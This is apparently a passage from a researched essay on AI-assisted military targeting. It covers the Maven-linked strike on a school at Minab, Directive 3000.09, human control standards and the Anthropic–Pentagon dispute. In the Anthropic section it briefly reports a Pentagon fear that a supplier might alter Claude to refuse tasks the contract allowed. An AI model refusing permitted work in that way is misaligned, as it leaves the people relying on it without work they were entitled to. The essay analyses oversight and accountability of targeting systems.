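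CNN's account best explains why nobody caught the error, because it identifies a check designed for old data, the people with authority over it and their reason for setting it aside. The old record was a necessary cause, but every large database contains old records, which is why the software had the warnings. Overreliance on Maven probably contributed, but the evidence is weaker because the officials described an expectation without saying which decisions it changed.

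All three explanations rely on anonymous sources whose motives readers do not know. An intelligence official may prefer to blame commanders, and a former official who worked on Maven may prefer to blame the database. Central Command's on-the-record statements are much more general. Its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI does the initial screening of data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said a human always makes the final decision on what to strike and when.

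Cooper's statement is consistent with every account of the failure, since each includes a human in the loop. But nobody seems to have been clearly assigned to check that this record was still accurate. Palantir considered that the government's job, some of the staff thought Maven was doing it, and the commanders who could have required the check waived it.

### How much Maven's speed mattered

Defense One (2026) argues that the strike shows Maven moving the targeting process faster than people can validate its steps. Lawfare instead blames the Pentagon's process rather than the presence of AI. The two views overlap more than they seem to, because the process included deciding how many targets to prepare, and Maven affected how many seemed possible.

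It is hard to say how much Maven affected the number of targets. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Cooper described the assault as nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which American forces planned without Maven. The two comparisons may use different measures, but Cooper's suggests that a very large opening attack was possible with older methods, given enough staff and preparation.

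Commanders had a military reason to hurry. A surprise attack works best if it hits many targets before the enemy can disperse or fire back, and a target list that takes another month to check may come too late. This is a strong argument for striking missile launchers on the first day, but a weaker one for striking a fixed building with a ten-year-old record, which planners could have moved to a later day while someone obtained a new picture.

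The United States also chose when to start the war, so it could have allowed time to check targets first. Twenty-five analysts dividing the work could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a five-day week. An hour would have been enough to compare an old satellite image of the school with a new one, if the analysts had access to both.

### An unpublished inquiry

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the standard check on what a strike hit. Those stages indicated that the United States was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary investigation had reached the same conclusion, and that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

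Cooper ordered a full investigation in March and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted the findings in April, but Central Command kept them under review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. On 23 October 2026, EconoTimes described the inquiry as still unpublished.

Cohen also reports in the CNN article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage, but Cohen's other sources said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

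The secrecy did practical as well as political harm. According to these sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Those commanders could have used the information to check their own target lists for similar errors.

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. The UN mission concluded in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission's report is not binding, but courts could eventually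 use it.

### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the software told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

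The public information may be the most useful addition. It gives reviewers evidence from outside the military database, which in Minab would have included the school's website. An automatic search also takes an analyst almost no time. The search will work less well where a school or clinic has no online presence, or where an enemy plants false information to protect a real base.

Maven still cannot correct the official database. If an analyst rejects a target because Maven has found a school there, someone must change the record, or the same site may appear on the next list. The revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 calls on the whole targeting enterprise to share standard data rather than rely on local databases, but it also says that no single system yet connects everyone involved.

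The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Пентагон может передать ИИ функцию выбора целей в бою*. That warning is harder to follow now that Maven checks for stale data. Staff who trusted it to do so before the strike were mistaken, but they now have better grounds for that trust and may be less likely to check the data themselves when Maven flags nothing. Central Command could test for this by planting outdated records in its exercises.

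More warnings also do little good if commanders can dismiss them as easily as they reportedly did in February. A stricter rule could keep a flagged site off the target list until someone obtains a recent image, with an exception only if a named commander records the reason. The warning and the reason would stay with the target so the lawyer and the officer giving the final order could see both. Such a rule would slow some urgent strikes. It is unclear from public accounts of Central Command's new procedures whether a senior officer can still approve a target based on old intelligence without rechecking it.

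## Rules on human judgement over the use of force

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It requires the armed forces to design weapons that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, and its glossary does not define "appropriate levels".

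Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version. Changing the phrase would probably have had diplomatic consequences, because it has been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

The vagueness can also be defended on practical grounds, because one fixed rule could hardly suit both a ship's gun facing a volley of missiles and a planner choosing a building to bomb. But a phrase that fits every weapon does little to help an inspector decide when one fails to comply.

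### What the directive asks of weapons and crews

The directive classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so a weapon set to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous.

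Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement when there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks are exempt if they target equipment rather than people. Patriot and Aegis appear to qualify for this exemption when they fire automatically at incoming missiles.

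Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on interfaces and training. The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. It must also clearly show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do, and must review that training so that crews understand the system's limits in realistic conditions.

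These rules address several of the failures described earlier. The Patriot tactical director who ordered launchers to "ready" did not realise that the system would then fire, and Gettysburg's crew did not know that their IFF was faulty. The rule on system status was already in force when Gettysburg fired in 2024, but it did not by itself give the crew a display that revealed the fault.

The directive applies to the whole Defense Department, including the regional commands. It does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. When the directive came out, the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic noted that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

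### Why targeting software may fall outside the directive

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems. A program that ranks buildings and passes the list to an officer does not fire anything. If the department classes it as a planning tool, none of the directive's rules on interfaces, testing or training apply to it.

The department could instead treat the program as part of a weapon system. It would then probably count as semi-autonomous, because that category includes systems that find possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank them, as long as the operator decides which to attack. The interface and training rules would apply, but the senior review would not.

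In both cases the operator's selection keeps the system out of the strictest category. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. This definition does not depend on how much the person knew, so an officer who clicks "accept" after five seconds has selected the target just as much as one who studies the site for an hour. Both officers have other duties, including those under the law of war and the directive's requirement of "appropriate care". But people had approved the target of the missiles that hit the school at Minab, so a rule about who selects the target would not have caught the error.

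The department could close part of this gap by applying the interface and training rules to any software that recommends or ranks targets, whether or not it counts as a weapon. The rules would still not cover maps and ordinary databases. This would keep them workable but leave out records like the one that listed the school as a naval facility.

### The orders of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the update.

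The White House's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI that respects the chain of command but doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A person on the loop can do that, so an update based on this definition would not need to require a person in the loop.

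Targeting doctrine is moving in a similar direction. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a new chapter of the unpublished April 2026 doctrine. The chapter envisions a shift from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The two don't strictly conflict, because the reply is about the present and the chapter is about a possible future, but the reply doesn't specify who determines which decisions are critical.

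The Pentagon is also building an organisation for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners now have their first deadlines. Congress may set its own limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

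### Judging each attack or setting the limits

Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control". It has no agreed definition, but a common reading is that a person who understands the target and its surroundings must decide on each attack and be able to stop it.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that this standard assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. It proposes applying mission command to machines instead. Under mission command, commanders leave subordinates to work out how to carry out their intent, within set limits and an accepted level of risk. Commanders would use their judgement mainly to set the intent and the limits, and would then monitor progress.

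Suppose a brigade commander wants to destroy rocket launchers in a valley before they can fire on a town at dawn. She has twenty armed drones that can recognise a launcher. One drone finds a lorry carrying a water-well drilling rig, which looks much like a launcher from above.

Under meaningful human control, the drone sends its pictures to an operator, who decides whether to attack the lorry. Under meaningful human command, the commander decides beforehand that the drones may attack only launchers, only in this valley and only until dawn. The commander also sets how closely a vehicle must match a launcher before a drone fires, and the drone then attacks without asking for approval. If a drone kills the lorry's driver, the operator answers for the death under the first standard and the commander under the second. The table covers responsibility within the force, which may differ from criminal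 guilt.

| What went wrong | Meaningful human control | Meaningful human command |
|---|---|---|
| The pictures clearly showed a drilling rig. | The operator who approved the attack | The commander, if she let drones fire on a weak match, or the testers, if they overstated the drone's accuracy |
| The pictures were blurred and the operator had five seconds. | Whoever set up a check that could not work | The commander, who decided how much evidence a drone needed |
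| The drone attacked outside the valley. | The operator, if the screen showed the location | Those who certified the drone, and the commander if she knew it strayed |

Meaningful human command has the advantage of putting responsibility on someone with authority and time to think, instead of on an operator who may review in name only. It would also have suited the choice of Lavender's threshold.

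Its weakness is that the commander has to judge before she knows the facts. If nobody has told her that people drill wells in the valley, her limits won't protect them. A human subordinate might notice the rig and realise she would not want it destroyed. Unlike a drone, he would also have to answer for ignoring her intent. Hepworth and colleagues rate machines "Yes and No" on several of the principles of mission command.

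Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). But he says people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend". That confidence would have to come from testing in places like the valley, with drilling rigs among the launchers.

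A force could also combine the two standards by having the drones refer doubtful matches to an operator whenever time allows. Directive 3000.09 already similarly requires a weapon to stop or request more input if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. The commander's drones would also need the senior review, because "launchers in this valley" describes a class of target rather than a specific group.

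### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, disagreed over who may set such limits. Anthropic wanted its contract to prohibit the use of its model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the contract allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit on these weapons than the Pentagon's own policy sets.

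Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon did not want a supplier restricting lawful military work. It also feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused tasks the contract allowed. The June memorandum addressed this concern by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

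The Pentagon's argument is strong against a sudden or hidden restriction, which could leave a staff without a tool in the middle of an operation. It is weaker against a limit written into a contract, because planners know about it in advance and can use something else for the excluded work. A supplier is well placed to make Anthropic's argument about reliability, though that argument would weaken as models improved. The belief that people should always make the final decision instead concerns public policy, and the Pentagon can fairly say that elected governments should settle it.

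After the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic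 trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, while other federal agencies can still use it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. Neither ruling settles how much human judgement a weapon requires.

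### The American and Chinese statements

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

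Even if both governments accept Bessent's version, "involved" is a weak standard. It covers an officer who watches an automatic system and can stop it, as well as someone who reviews its decisions in name only. Without an agreed text, neither government can hold the other to a stricter meaning.

### A person in the loop and the process behind the decision

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that putting a person in the loop does not solve the problem of targeting mistakes. She says the person may defer to the machine, misread its display or interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. She proposes a sound process for choosing targets, designed around the weaknesses of both people and software, in an institution that uses AI only where it is suitable.

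Correcting one of her examples helps her case. A sailor typed the F-14 label for the airliner that Vincennes shot down, and the people around him passed the error on, whereas she writes that Aegis mislabelled the aircraft.

Crootof also thinks armed forces have too little reason to improve the process. Criminal law punishes wilful acts, so usually nobody is liable for an honest mistake in war and its victims have no remedy. She wants a system that compensates civilians even when nobody has committed a crime, partly because the cost and publicity would push commanders to prevent future accidents.

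The military replies that added checks take time and people can die because of the delay. A launcher that survives ten more minutes, for example, may fire on a barracks or a town. According to the June memorandum, earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". The new targeting doctrine cites the speed of future war.

Crootof answers that mistakes also waste weapons and effort. She cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations fell, the rate of successful missions rose. This is evidence that care and effectiveness can go together, but it doesn't prove that care caused the success. Better intelligence could have improved both rates, and raids in Afghanistan are a poor guide to defending against a missile attack.

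Whether checking targets before a strike saves lives overall depends on what happens during the delay. In an invented example, a force plans to strike 100 launchers, but two are really civilian vehicles with five people in each. A ten-minute check catches one of the two mistakes and saves five lives. If five of the real launchers fire during the delay and each kills four people, the delay leads to twenty deaths. If the targets are instead 100 empty-looking buildings, two of which have five people inside, the check still saves five lives, and the delay may harm nobody.

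The operator cannot make this calculation, because it depends on how often launchers fire, how often the software makes mistakes and how much risk to its own people the force will accept to protect civilians. Commanders and their staffs have to settle those questions for each kind of target before the software makes its first recommendation.
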